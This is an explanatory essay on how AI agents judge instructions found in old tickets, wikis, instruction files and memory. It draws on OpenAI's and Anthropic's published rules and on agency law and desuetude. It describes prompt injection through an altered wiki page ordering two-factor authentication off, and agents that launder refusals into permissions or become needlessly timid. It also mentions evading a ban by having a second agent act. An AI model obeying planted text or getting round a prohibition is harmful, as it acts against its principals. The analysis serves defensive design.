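# How AI agents should weigh instructions found in old organizational records

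## Why an instruction in an old record is hard to judge

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools (programs that search, open files, run commands or send messages), reading what they return and acting on it. Companies give their agents much of the written material that employees use, such as wikis, tickets, project documentation and notes from earlier jobs. Much of this material consists of instructions to do something every week, for example, or never to touch something. Some of these instructions still hold, others were right when written but have since lapsed, and a few came from people who had no authority to give them. The agent often has little more than the text to help it tell which are which.

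Suppose an employee asks an agent, on a Tuesday morning, to free disk space on the server that runs the company's payment service. Log files fill most of the disk. The agent searches the company's records for guidance and finds a three-year-old ticket, an entry in the system where staff record requests and problems, with the line "purge the log directory every Friday". The ticket's author has left the company. The agent also finds an undated wiki page with the line "never restart the payment server in business hours". Both lines matter to the job because old logs are the obvious thing to delete, and deleting them may not free the space until the program that was writing them restarts.

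A new employee in this situation would ask someone. The agent may be able to ask too, but an agent that asks about every such instruction is not much use. If it guesses instead and is wrong, the logs may be permanently lost, or customers may lose their connection halfway through a payment.

### What reaches the agent as an instruction

The ticket and the wiki page are both records, which are stored text that the agent reads while working. Each contains a directive, which is a command to do something or not to do it. Whether a directive is also an instruction to the agent depends partly on who it comes from. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "principals" for those whose instructions a model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The model should also consider the interests of third parties, but it does not work for them. In the payment server example, the principals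 are the employee who made the request and the company that set the agent up. The ticket's author is harder to classify, because that person may well have spoken for the company but was writing three years ago, to human colleagues.

An instruction's authority also depends on how the text reaches the agent. The software around a model gives it a list of messages, each labeled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, distinguishes messages from OpenAI, the developer of an application, the user, the model and tools. When the agent calls a tool, the software adds the result to the conversation as a tool message and runs the model again. So the request to free disk space arrives as a user message, while the ticket and the wiki page arrive as tool output. Under OpenAI's rules, tool output has no authority unless someone with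 authority gives it some.

Lending authority in this way is delegation. A user can do it explicitly ("follow the steps on this wiki page") or implicitly. In OpenAI's example of implicit delegation, a user asks a coding assistant to build a feature and would expect it to follow the project's AGENTS or README files. It is doubtful that the employee who asked for disk space meant to delegate anything to a three-year-old ticket, since the employee has probably never seen it.

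Instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, take another route, since a coding agent loads them at the start of every session. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, places the file in a user message, under a preamble with an order to adhere to it. The project's actual code reaches the model only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. The purge line would therefore reach the model as information if it were in a ticket and as an order if it were in an instruction file, even if its wording and age were the same. The route depends on where somebody put the text, so it doesn't show whether the text is still right.

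The remaining kind of record is memory, which consists of notes that an agent system saves from earlier work and supplies to the agent later. In Claude Code, the model writes these notes, while people write the instruction files. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory notes load into every session, according to Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*.

### What the records keep about author and date

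Tickets usually keep the most information, including a name, a date and a status, but the name can be lost. Atlassian, which makes the ticket system Jira, explains that when an administrator deletes a departed employee's account, the person's name changes to "Former user" and only an account number remains. Without the name, a reader loses the easiest way to find out whether the purge order came from the head of operations or a summer intern.

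Wiki software commonly stores a history of each page, including who made each change and when. But an agent's search tool may return only the body of the page, in which case the agent sees no date for it.

Teams share instruction files through version control, which logs who changed which line and when, but the plain text that loads into a session includes none of that history. A maintainer might add an HTML comment for colleagues, such as "last checked in March", but Claude Code strips these comments before the file reaches the model. The agent sees them only if it opens the file with its reading tool.

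The date of a file's last edit can also mislead, because people may edit a file without rereading every line. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examines three lines from the instruction files of active software projects. Each was correct when the maintainers wrote it and became wrong when they moved some code. People then edited the three files 2, 13 and 4 times, but the wrong lines remained.

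A memory can lose its source as well as its date. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace what agents rely on, recommends that every memory entry record its source type, time, author, supporting evidence and update history, and how the system transformed the original. Without these, anyone who checks the entry later has only its wording to examine. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) makes a useful distinction between a claim's source and the actions it may authorize. It uses the term "authority collapse" for cases where writing a memory erases the source information that had kept a claim from being used to justify more than it should. For example, if a colleague remarks in chat that the old logs can probably go, the saved note might read "old logs may be deleted", which omits both the speaker and the uncertainty.

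### Three separate questions

An agent that finds an instruction in an old record has to judge whether its author had the authority to issue it, whether it is still in force, and whether it applies to the current task. An instruction is still in force if someone validly issued it and the organization would still want people to follow it now. These questions are easy to confuse because a colleague who said "yes, that's the rule" would answer all three at once, while an agent can seldom answer them all from a record.

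An instruction can stop applying without anyone cancelling it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit invalidation, where somebody marks an item as revoked or replaced, from implicit invalidation, where a premise changes but nobody updates the item. Its example is a train recommendation that becomes useless once the traveller's destination changes, although no later message mentions the train. The same could happen to the purge ticket. Suppose the finance department decided last year to keep payment logs for twelve months to settle disputes with customers, but nobody in finance had heard of the ticket, so nobody closed it.

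An instruction may not apply to the case at hand even when nothing else is wrong with it. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, by Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues at the software firm SAP Signavio, gives an example. A company's operating procedure lets staff accept invoices that differ from the order by less than EUR 250 if the supplier is a preferred one. A separate procurement policy sends every deviation on medical equipment to compliance review, whatever the amount. An agent that accepts a EUR 40 discrepancy on a medical device has followed a genuine, current rule but broken the procurement policy. In the payment server case, the doubts are more ordinary. It is Tuesday, not Friday, the "log directory" of three years ago may have been on another machine, and restarting one program may or may not count as restarting the server.

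TRACE is a software layer that decides which saved memories an agent may act on when it rejoins a team after an absence. An item must pass four tests, one for each of the three questions and one for provenance, which requires a receipt linking the item to its source. Xiong and colleagues keep the tests separate so that a record from someone without authority cannot pass just because it is recent. They add that a stale item may have an authentic receipt and a current one may have none. A receipt could therefore prove who wrote the purge ticket without showing whether anyone should still follow it.

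### Four histories behind the same words

The line in the ticket could have any of these histories, and it would look the same under all of them.

| Case | How the line "purge the log directory every Friday" came to be there |
|---|---|
| In force | The operations manager set the rule, and the company would give the same order today. |
| Stale | The manager set the rule. The company later decided to keep its payment logs, and nobody closed the ticket. |
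| Never authorized | A contractor, tired of alerts about full disks, wrote it down. Nobody responsible for the logs agreed. |
| Planted | Someone who wanted the logs gone wrote it in the hope that an agent or an employee would act on it. |

A directive that nobody authorized can enter a record without an attacker or even a careless contractor. In an experiment in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) that involved no attacker, researchers wrote an agent's own log lines back into the history from which a model composed its memory. Over three rounds, the model created 171 records of permissions based only on those log lines, compared with 4 when the added text was neutral. Nearly all the resulting failures came from reading an escalation, a refusal or an order as a grant of permission.

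Planted text, also called prompt injection, is the best known of the four cases. Someone puts text in material an agent will read, to make the agent act against its principals. In an example from OpenAI's rules, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on an internal wiki page that an intruder has altered. The assistant should notice the strange parts and ask before acting. Those parts are easy to notice because they are orders to switch off two-factor authentication and make outsiders administrators. But an order to delete old logs would not look strange in a company where people do delete them.

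A stale instruction is even harder to catch by being suspicious of it. Its author was honest and had the right to give it, its purpose was sensible, and it will pass every authenticity check. It became wrong because something changed elsewhere after it was written.

### Recorded facts and choices

Some directives are easier to check than others. Xu and Wu point out that a line such as "Use print() for progress messages" has the form of a command but records how the code looked when somebody wrote it. An agent can check that line against the code, and if every module now uses a logging library, the line no longer describes the project. "Run the tests before you commit" is harder to check because it expresses a choice about how people should work, and nothing in the code could make it false. If nobody has run the tests for a month, they may all just be breaking the rule.

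A line in a real record often contains both a fact and a choice. One case from Mehtiyev and colleagues is a test command from pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs. The command named a folder, and in July 2026 the maintainers moved the tests to a different one. The recorded fact (the tests are in this folder) was then out of date, but the choice to check this part of the program with these tests still stood. A sensible reader looks for the new folder and runs the tests there, rather than obeying the line as written or discarding it. Xu and Wu found a similar mixture at Supabase, a database company. For 13 days after its dashboard moved to version 19 of the React library, a file for agents still described it as a version 18 project and advised them to skip the newer patterns. That advice depended on the version number, a fact that anyone could look up.

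Checking has limits even for facts. Comparing an instruction file with the code can reveal a mismatch, but not which of the two is out of date. Xu and Wu built their test projects so that the file was always the old one. In a working team, the code can be out of date instead, such as when the team writes a new convention into the file and takes three months to change the code.

The purge line mostly records a choice, though some related facts can be checked. If the directory holds a year's worth of logs, nobody has been purging it on Fridays. The company may have dropped the rule, but it is just as possible that an automatic clean-up job broke last winter and nobody noticed, which would also explain why the disk is full. The restart rule offers even less to check. If all past restarts took place at night, that fits the rule but doesn't show who would object to one at eleven in the morning.

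### Obeying everything and ignoring everything

An agent can go wrong by following an instruction that no longer applies. In March, Fortune (2026) covered a run of outages at Amazon's online store and a dispute over how far AI tools were to blame. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Although a person took the last step, the episode shows how an AI tool can obscure the age of a page, because its advice sounds current even when the source is old.

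The opposite error is to ignore instructions that still apply. An agent that treats every old record as background will restart the payment server at eleven, commit code without running the tests, and approve the medical invoice that should have gone to compliance. This error probably attracts less attention, because an overlooked rule tends to go unreported when nothing breaks. It can also take the form of timidity, where an agent doesn't take actions it is permitted to take. In the experiment with log lines, the corrupted memories mainly reduced legitimate work. By the third round, the agent's rate of permitted actions was 14.3 points below the comparison, while unauthorized actions rose by less than three points.

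An agent cannot obey every instruction it finds, even if none of them is harmful, because records contradict each other. Kirchdorfer and colleagues imagine the company lowering its EUR 250 threshold to EUR 100. If several agents each have their own copy of the rule, some copies will change and some will not, and no agent can obey both versions. Ignoring every instruction would be consistent, but it would discard the knowledge that made the records worth giving to an agent.

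Xiong and colleagues tested both policies on several sets of cases, one of which balances cases where an agent's old information still holds against cases where it has gone stale. On that set, wiping the memory rejected all of the invalid information but kept none of the valid information. Restoring everything scored 50% on each measure, averaged over the two kinds of case. TRACE, which judges items one by one, kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information, depending on the model, and rejected at least 98.4% of the invalid information.

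Obeying recent records and ignoring old ones doesn't help much either. A two-year cut-off would exclude the purge ticket, perhaps rightly, but it couldn't be applied to the wiki page, which has no date. The ban on daytime restarts could be ten years old and still be sound, as long as customers pay during the day.

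## What AI developers' published rules say

Two AI companies have published rules that bear on which old instructions an agent should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks the sources an instruction can come from. Anthropic relies more on judgment, as Askell and Carlsmith explain in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. They argue that strict rules often fail to anticipate a situation and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly. The same can happen when an agent follows a stale instruction.

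Both documents describe intended behavior, and both companies admit that their models fall short of it. OpenAI repeated the admission when it revised the Spec in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Seven months earlier, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests for how well models follow the Spec. Anthropic promises to use its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, to disclose where Claude departs from the constitution. So the rules show what an agent's maker would count as a mistake in the payment server case, but not how often an agent makes it.

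### Versions and dates

OpenAI revises its Model Spec every few months. The changes below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and, for the latest version, from *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Newsroom America and Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | New order of authority levels; rules on how far an agent may act alone and on side effects |
| October 27, 2025 | Relevant tool output may carry implied authority |
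| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users under 18; minor edits |
| August 18, 2026 | Guidance on teenagers, false premises and the limits of models |
| October 29, 2026 | Reorganization around five values; guidance on context and memories; side-effect rule moved to a lower level |

This section describes the provisions on tool output as of October 27, 2025. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the October 2026 text with the previous version and found that the "chain of command", OpenAI's name for its ranking, was "fundamentally unchanged". Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026 and expects to revise it.

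To keep old copies of its rules from confusing a model, OpenAI says the model should pursue only the goals that follow from the version it was trained on, and ignore earlier, later and alternative versions. An agent reading a company's wiki seldom finds such a definite statement of which version of a rule applies.

### OpenAI's ranking of sources

OpenAI gives every instruction one of six levels, from the highest to the lowest:

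1. **Root:** rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI sets in the Spec or sends in system messages.
3. **Developer:** instructions from whoever builds the application.
4. **User:** instructions from the person using it.
5. **Guideline:** defaults in the Spec that context alone can override.
6. **No Authority:** tool output, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text in other messages.

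Under the Spec, the model first gathers candidate instructions from the Spec itself and from the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. Instructions in tool output count as candidates only if an applicable instruction gives that output authority.

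By default, the purge ticket therefore has no authority. This would be true even if the chief executive had written it yesterday, or if the employee pasted it into the request in quotation marks. OpenAI's main reason for this rule is prompt injection. Without clear marking, it may be extremely difficult for a model to distinguish planted instructions from the developer's.

Ranking instructions by channel is less reliable because software can move text from one channel to another. Claude Code, for example, puts instruction files in a user message. Under OpenAI's scheme, unquoted text there would have the user's authority, however old it was. Experiments have found agents following outdated files over the current code.

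### How a record acquires authority

A principal can give a text authority, either in full or only for certain purposes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a customer service assistant that may not offer free shipping. The developer quotes a customer's preferences and tells the assistant to use them for style only. The quoted text asks for a thank-you at the end of each reply and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should say thank you and refuse the discount. A company could limit the authority of its records in the same way, for example by telling an agent to follow the operations wiki on restarts and to treat closed tickets as background.

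Most requests don't explicitly delegate authority to other text, so implied delegation matters. OpenAI expects a coding assistant to follow relevant code comments as well as a project's AGENTS and README files. According to the October 2025 release note, the assistant should treat such text as authoritative only when doing so fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

The model should judge how far implied delegation reaches by considering which tool call produced the text, how closely the text relates to the user's instructions, and how much the user probably knows about it and controls it. In OpenAI's examples, the model should usually trust an AGENTS.md file that the team keeps in the project's directory more than a file called stuff.txt in the user's downloads, and it shouldn't trust a random web page at all.

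This comparison mainly concerns who could have put the text there, so it helps guard against text planted by strangers but does little to show whether the text is current. The wrong test command in pyflow and the outdated React advice at Supabase were both in the projects' own files for agents, which rank near the top of OpenAI's scale.

### Four responses to a directive in tool output

For directives that reach the model through a tool, OpenAI lists four responses. The examples in the table extend the payment server case.

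| Directive | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly unrelated to the task | Ignore it | A line in the ticket about ordering printer toner |
| Clearly intended and low risk | Follow it | "Note the free space before and after a clean-up" |
| Possibly intended, but could have serious side effects | Ask | "Purge the log directory every Friday" |
| Anything else | Make a best guess and state the assumption prominently in the final answer | "Move old logs to the archive disk", where there are two archive disks |

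Asking for confirmation causes delay, and OpenAI warns that an agent that does so for trivial actions could also train its user to approve everything automatically. An employee who has approved twelve requests in one morning may approve the next without reading it, even if it is the one about the logs.

The word "intended" in the table is difficult to apply. The employee presumably wants the agent to respect company rules in general and has no view on this ticket. OpenAI's rule on mistaken instructions helps somewhat, because it directs the model to consider an instruction's purpose and context as well as its wording. That works for the pyflow command, because a sensible reader can tell from its purpose to use the new test folder. It works less well for the purge line, which was presumably meant to keep the disk from filling. That purpose still holds, but the finance department now needs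 the logs, and the agent can't learn this from the line's wording or purpose.

### Unclear origins and later messages

The Spec calls for special care when it is unclear where an instruction came from. OpenAI mentions a user who pastes in text without reading it closely, and a user who delegates authority to a web page that an attacker has changed since the user last looked. In such cases the model should lean toward asking before taking any potentially harmful action. A ticket whose author appears only as "Former user" seems to qualify, although OpenAI's examples all involve malicious text.

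In the example of the altered wiki page, the user has explicitly delegated authority, but the assistant in OpenAI's model answer still waits for the user to confirm before making any changes, including the ordinary ones.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in October 2026 teach little about difficult cases because their answers are overdetermined. The same criticism applies to this older example, which is also easy. If the page had contained a procedure that was correct last year, nothing in it would have looked suspicious, and the assistant would have had no obvious reason to stop.

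The rule that later messages replace earlier ones looks more promising for stale text. An instruction lapses if a later message at the same level contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, for instance by changing the context. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should treat the earlier context as relevant where that is plausible, considering cues such as the time between messages.

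But "later" here refers to the order of messages in a conversation. If the agent opens the finance department's new retention policy and then the old purge ticket, the ticket comes later in the conversation, even though it was written years before the policy. To apply the idea to records, an agent would have to compare the dates they were written, and the wiki page has no date.

### Memories and predicted wishes

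The October 2026 revision addresses old information more directly. Newsroom America describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. Mowshowitz reports that the model should adapt to such context without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. A saved note that the employee usually deletes old logs would then help the agent interpret "free some disk space", but it wouldn't override an instruction to keep this month's files.

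OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. The passages Mowshowitz quotes from the Spec limit that judgment. The model may consider how a person would respond to overlooked consequences, and may raise them, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as a decision the person has already made. An agent that suspects the restart ban has lapsed, and thinks the company would probably drop it, should therefore say so and leave the decision to the company. Mowshowitz also reports a new note against getting around a prohibition by delegation or indirect action, so the agent couldn't have a second agent restart the server.

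The same revision moved the rule on side effects from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports an assessment by Anthropic's Opus model that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

### Anthropic's rule: information to take into account

Anthropic's rules have fewer levels of authority. Claude's principals are Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on Claude) and users. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, because these sources are not principals. In Askell and Carlsmith's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should take into account that the email contains them when it decides how to act on its principals' guidance, but should not carry them out directly.

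Taking a directive into account means working out what it is evidence of. The purge ticket is evidence that somebody once considered the logs disposable and that the disk has probably filled before. The agent might still delete logs if everything else supported doing so, but it would be acting on the employee's request, with the ticket as a supporting fact. Once the agent learns that finance now keeps payment logs for twelve months, the ticket is no longer a good reason to delete them, even if nobody has cancelled it.

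Anthropic says Claude should give operators the same benefit of the doubt that a new employee gives a manager. The employee usually assumes an unexplained instruction has a sensible business reason, even without being able to name it. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. The restart ban would do well on this test, since it's easy to guess that the company doesn't want to cut customers off in the middle of a payment.

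However, the comparison fits old records only loosely. The new employee's manager gave the instruction recently and still works there. Someone who finds the same instruction on an undated page has good reason to assume it once made sense, but less reason to assume it still does.

Anthropic also treats requests for more caution differently from requests for less. If text in a user's message claims, without proof, to come from the operator, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's trust, but can be less wary if the text asks Claude to be safer or more careful. For example, if the operator allows swearing and the unverified text forbids it, Claude can stop swearing, because it would do that for a user anyway. By the same reasoning, an agent working from old records could accept the restart ban on weaker evidence than the purge order. Wrongly following the ban would also do less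 harm than wrongly following the purge order.

The cautious choice isn't always easy to identify, though. Obeying a ban on restarts is cautious while the server works. But if a full disk has already stopped payments and only a restart will free the space, obeying the ban prolongs the outage.

### Approvals that arrive second-hand

The constitution's rules on approvals come closest to addressing old permissions. When another AI agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action. The authority to approve can't grow as it passes down a chain of agents. Claude should check consequential approvals against other available information, especially if the action is harmful or irrevocable. When Claude writes memories for itself, it should make any approvals in them easy to verify.

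Anthropic wrote this provision for groups of agents, but a ticket can relay an approval much as an intermediary agent does. "Weekly purge approved by operations" is a report of an approval, and an agent can check it by looking for the operations team's own record or asking someone on the team. If each note pointed to the message in which somebody gave the approval, the provision would also guard against the failure in the log-line experiment, where a model turned escalations and refusals into permissions.

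### The two old instructions under both sets of rules

Under both companies' rules, the agent should stop before purging anything. Under OpenAI's, the ticket has no authority of its own, the employee has probably not delegated any to it, and deletion could do serious harm, so the agent should ask. Under Anthropic's, the ticket is information about an old practice, and the agent should confirm it before taking an irrevocable step. The agent can still work in the meantime. OpenAI recommends backups and trial runs before irreversible steps, and in its example of an email clean-up, the assistant offers to archive old messages instead of deleting them. Anthropic wants Claude to look for reversible ways to keep working while it waits for an answer. Here, the agent could compress the old logs or move them to another disk, either of which might solve the employee's problem without anyone having to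 decide whether the ticket still applies.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules also lead to the same answer on the restart ban, but for different reasons. Under OpenAI's rules, an agent would be careful about a daytime restart even without the wiki page, because a restart could disrupt people outside the conversation. The page adds a reason to wait, and waiting is usually low risk. Under Anthropic's rules, an agent gives unexplained instructions the benefit of the doubt and scrutinizes cautious ones less, which also favors waiting if those provisions extend to records. Under both, the agent should put off the restart until the evening and tell the employee why. If payments are already failing, it should ask at once.

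The two documents differ more in emphasis than in result. OpenAI describes its assistant as a conscientious employee who may politely push back, while Anthropic compares its assistant to a new employee who gives the manager the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI names the project files that a user would expect an agent to follow. Anthropic's general rule could cover the same files, since a user who asks for work on a project normally wants the agent to respect the project's conventions.

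OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are most likely to conflict when a cautious instruction comes from a doubtful source. Suppose the agent finds a stray file in a downloads folder containing the instruction "never move or delete payment logs". OpenAI's trust comparison gives the agent grounds to discount it. Anthropic's rules treat cautious instructions with less suspicion, which gives the agent grounds to comply, at least until someone answers its question about the instruction. Complying would protect the logs, but it would also let anyone who can save a file delay the work.

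### Age, departed authors and lapsed approvals

Neither company says how an instruction's weight should change with its age. The October 2025 Spec mentions the time between messages as one cue, and Newsroom America and Mowshowitz mention no age limit among the October 2026 additions. Anthropic asks Claude to trust a channel according to its security, which depends on who can write to it and how easily someone could corrupt it. By that standard, a locked wiki page would rate as very secure even if nobody had edited it for ten years.

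An author's departure makes no formal difference either. Any authority the ticket has must come from a current principal, so it had none of its own while its author worked at the company and has none now. This position is coherent, but it leaves the agent to judge whether today's employee or company would want it to rely on the words of someone who has left. The rules contain only general advice about context and intent.

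OpenAI has a strict rule on when approval lapses, but it covers permission given directly to an agent, not permission found in old records. Before an agent takes on a complex task, it and the user should agree on a scope of autonomy, which covers permitted goals, acceptable side effects and the points at which the agent must check in. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Permission recorded in a ticket has no expiry date unless its author added one.

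The rules also depend on the person who answers the agent's question knowing the answer. In OpenAI's examples, an agent that is unsure asks the user. In the payment server case, the user is an employee who wants disk space and may not know about the finance department's decision. If the employee says "yes, go ahead" in good faith, the agent will have a clear, recent instruction from a principal to delete records that the company means to keep.

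## How law and organizations decide that an instruction has lapsed

Courts, hospitals and public offices had to deal with old instructions long before AI agents did. Someone has to decide whether a power of attorney is still valid when a niece presents it nine months after her uncle signed it, or whether a law still applies when a prosecutor charges a restaurant under it after officials have ignored it for decades. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say how much an instruction's age should matter, but judges and administrators have had to decide, and their answers differ.

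### What the principal wants now

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, such as a buyer who signs contracts for a company. Lawyers call the buyer an agent and the company the principal, but this section calls the agent a "representative" to avoid confusion with software. The standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which courts often follow although it isn't a statute. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a representative has actual authority if, at the time of acting, he or she reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the action. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so these rules apply to an AI agent only by analogy.

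A representative needs authority at the time of the act. A buyer whose company asked for steel in January can order it in June only if it is still reasonable then to think the company wants steel. The principal's aims matter as well as the wording of the instruction. Under another Restatement rule, which Open Casebook's *Agency Law* reproduces, authority extends to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the representative reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act.

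A principal can revoke a representative's authority, but the revocation takes effect only when the representative has notice of it. Authority also ends without revocation once circumstances have changed so much that the representative should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implied Termination* (2016) gives the example of a buyer who is told to buy silver, which then doubles in price overnight. A sensible buyer would call the principal before buying. Finance's decision to keep payment logs is the same kind of change.

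Time alone can also end authority. Authority with no stated end lasts for a reasonable time, which depends on the kind of act, how formal the authorization was and how likely the principal's purposes are to change. In *Beaucar v. Bristol Federal Savings & Loan Ass'n* (Kosicki, 1969), a man in hospital signed a power of attorney naming his niece, who kept it for nine months before using it to request money from two banks. Neither paid, and the Connecticut court ruled for them mainly because the man had been mentally incompetent when he signed. It also accepted that nine months was too long to wait, even if the document had been valid.

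The court treated the question as one of fact, so nine months isn't a general limit. It also put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the authority has ended. In a 1958 Kansas decision quoted in USLegal's *Duration and Termination of Agency*, the court similarly presumed that an agency continues until enough time has passed to destroy the presumption. This resembles authority decay, the decline over time in the probability that an unconfirmed directive is still in force, although the judges didn't quantify it.

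Under Kosicki's factors, the old purge order for the payment server would lapse much sooner than the old restart ban. The purge order is an informal note about an irreversible act, and companies often change their minds about which data to keep. The purpose of the restart ban is less likely to change.

### Authority that only seems to exist

Suppose a company dismisses its buyer but doesn't tell a supplier who has dealt with him for years. If the buyer places one more order and the supplier ships it, the company may well have to pay, because the buyer still had apparent authority. Someone has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes they have authority, based on something the principal (here, the company) said or did. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority, and ends only when the outsider's belief is no longer reasonable.

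According to the New York State Bar Association (2020), anyone who deals with a representative must make reasonable efforts to find out how far that person's authority goes. USLegal says that someone dealing with a representative has notice that the appointment is over if they know the principal has appointed someone else for the same purpose. For an AI agent reading a wiki, the nearest equivalent might be finding a newer page on the same procedure, maintained by another team.

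Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency*, apparent authority can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed representative. By analogy, the heading "official policy" on a wiki page is poor evidence that the page is official, since whoever wrote the page could have written the heading. Better evidence would come from the company, for example if it had told the agent to use that wiki or had allowed only the operations team to edit the page.

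Apparent authority is also the wrong standard for deciding what to do. It protects outsiders who relied on a false impression, whereas a representative has a duty to stay within actual authority. An agent that deleted the logs because of a convincing ticket could explain its mistake, but the company would still have lost logs it wanted to keep.

### Laws that nobody enforces

Under the doctrine of desuetude, people can cancel a law by ignoring it. The doctrine goes back at least to Roman law, where the people could repeal a law by silent agreement as well as by vote, according to the Digest of Justinian.

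Scotland accepts a narrow form of the doctrine. In a written answer in the UK Parliament's *Acts of Parliaments of Scotland*, the minister Lord James Douglas-Hamilton explained that courts presume an unrepealed Act of the old Scottish Parliament to be in force. To rebut the presumption, someone must prove contrary practice, not just disuse.

The presumption can be hard to overcome. Stevenson's *APS and asps* (2018) describes a case reported in 1992, in which a father sought legal authority over the affairs of his 23-year-old daughter, who had been seriously injured in infancy. He could find no modern remedy and relied on the Curators Act 1585. The judge rejected an argument that the Act was no longer in force. *Pre-1707 statutes still in force* (Records of the Parliaments of Scotland, 2017) lists 83 Acts of the old parliament that had survived at least in part.

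West Virginia accepts desuetude for some criminal laws. Neely (1992), in *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz*, dealt with a lawyer whose father had discovered that a manager at his oil company had embezzled nearly $400,000. The lawyer negotiated repayment and offered not to involve the police if the manager paid. A 1923 statute made such bargains a crime, but the court found no reported prosecution under it since 1938. It set three conditions for desuetude:

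- The statute forbids something that is wrong only because the law forbids it, unlike murder.
- People have broken it openly and widely for a long period.
- The authorities have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

Neely declined to set a number of years and noted that the legislature could revive any such law by passing it again. The court struck down only part of the statute. Victims could now bargain for the return of their money, but demanding more than they had lost remained illegal. An old directive can also lapse in part. For example, a company might stop purging payment logs but still want to purge debugging logs from the same directory.

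England doesn't accept desuetude, the doctrine that a law lapses through long disuse. The Law Commission (2024), which reviews the law and recommends repeals, quotes Francis Bacon's 1616 complaint about statutes that were "sleeping and not of use but yet snaring and in force". In 1818 an English court held that a defendant could still choose trial by combat, and Parliament had to pass a law to abolish the practice.

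Where disuse can't cancel a law, somebody has to find obsolete provisions and repeal them. The Scottish Law Commission's *Background to statute law revision* lists what this work commonly removes, including references to dissolved bodies and superseded Acts, and one-off duties already completed. An agent could look for similar signs in a ticket, such as a team that no longer exists or a migration that finished two years ago.

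### The Thompson case

The best-known American rejection of desuetude is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953). Prosecutors had charged a Washington restaurant with refusing to serve Black customers, a crime under local Acts of 1872 and 1873. The restaurant's side argued that officials had licensed restaurants for 75 years without regard to the Acts. The Court held that officials cannot repeal a law by failing to enforce it, because repealing laws, like enacting them, is the legislature's job. It said long disuse might justify leniency toward someone who had never heard of the law, but did not affect the law's validity.

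The facts show why a court might not want disuse to cancel a law. The Acts protected Black customers against restaurants and officials who preferred to ignore those laws. If disuse had cancelled the Acts, the people breaking them would in effect have repealed them. The same can happen in a company, where the staff who skip a safety check may be the ones it was meant to restrain.

The Court also considered whether newer rules had replaced the old ones. A later law generally overrides an earlier one that conflicts with it, even without mentioning it. But the city's newer restaurant regulations covered health and safety, not whom a restaurant must serve, so they did not repeal the Acts. Similarly, a new server guide that doesn't mention restarts wouldn't cancel the restart ban. Finance's retention policy conflicts with the purge ticket and would override it if finance has the authority to decide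 how long the company keeps its logs.

Neely read another Supreme Court case, Poe v. Ullman (1961), as support for desuetude. The Court had declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives because the state had hardly ever enforced it since 1879. But the ban remained law, and Connecticut enforced it again soon afterward, so decades of disuse were a poor guide to what the state would do.

### Calabresi's proposal

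In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale, suggested that courts should be able to treat a statute that has lost majority support much like an outdated precedent. Judges can revise old precedents that no longer fit the rest of the law, but they must apply an old statute until the legislature changes it. Legislatures are slow, and a small group can often block a repeal, so a statute may survive long after most people have stopped supporting it.

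A court would first ask whether the statute still fitted the surrounding law, including newer statutes and decisions. If it didn't, and the legislature probably wouldn't pass it again, the court could set it aside or threaten to do so unless the legislature reconsidered. The proposal would therefore shift the burden of acting to supporters of an outdated law, who would need a legislative majority to keep or re-enact it.

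The main objection is that this would let judges, who are often unelected, set aside valid laws based on a guess about what the legislature would do. A judge who dislikes a statute may be too quick to find it obsolete. Legislators may also have left the statute alone because they are content with it.

An agent that drops a rule because it is sure the company would drop it too is open to the same objection. OpenAI's rules support that objection, since they don't let the model treat its prediction as the person's decision. Calabresi's safeguard also depends on being able to reverse a mistake, as a legislature can by passing a statute again. A company that deletes logs without a backup can't restore them.

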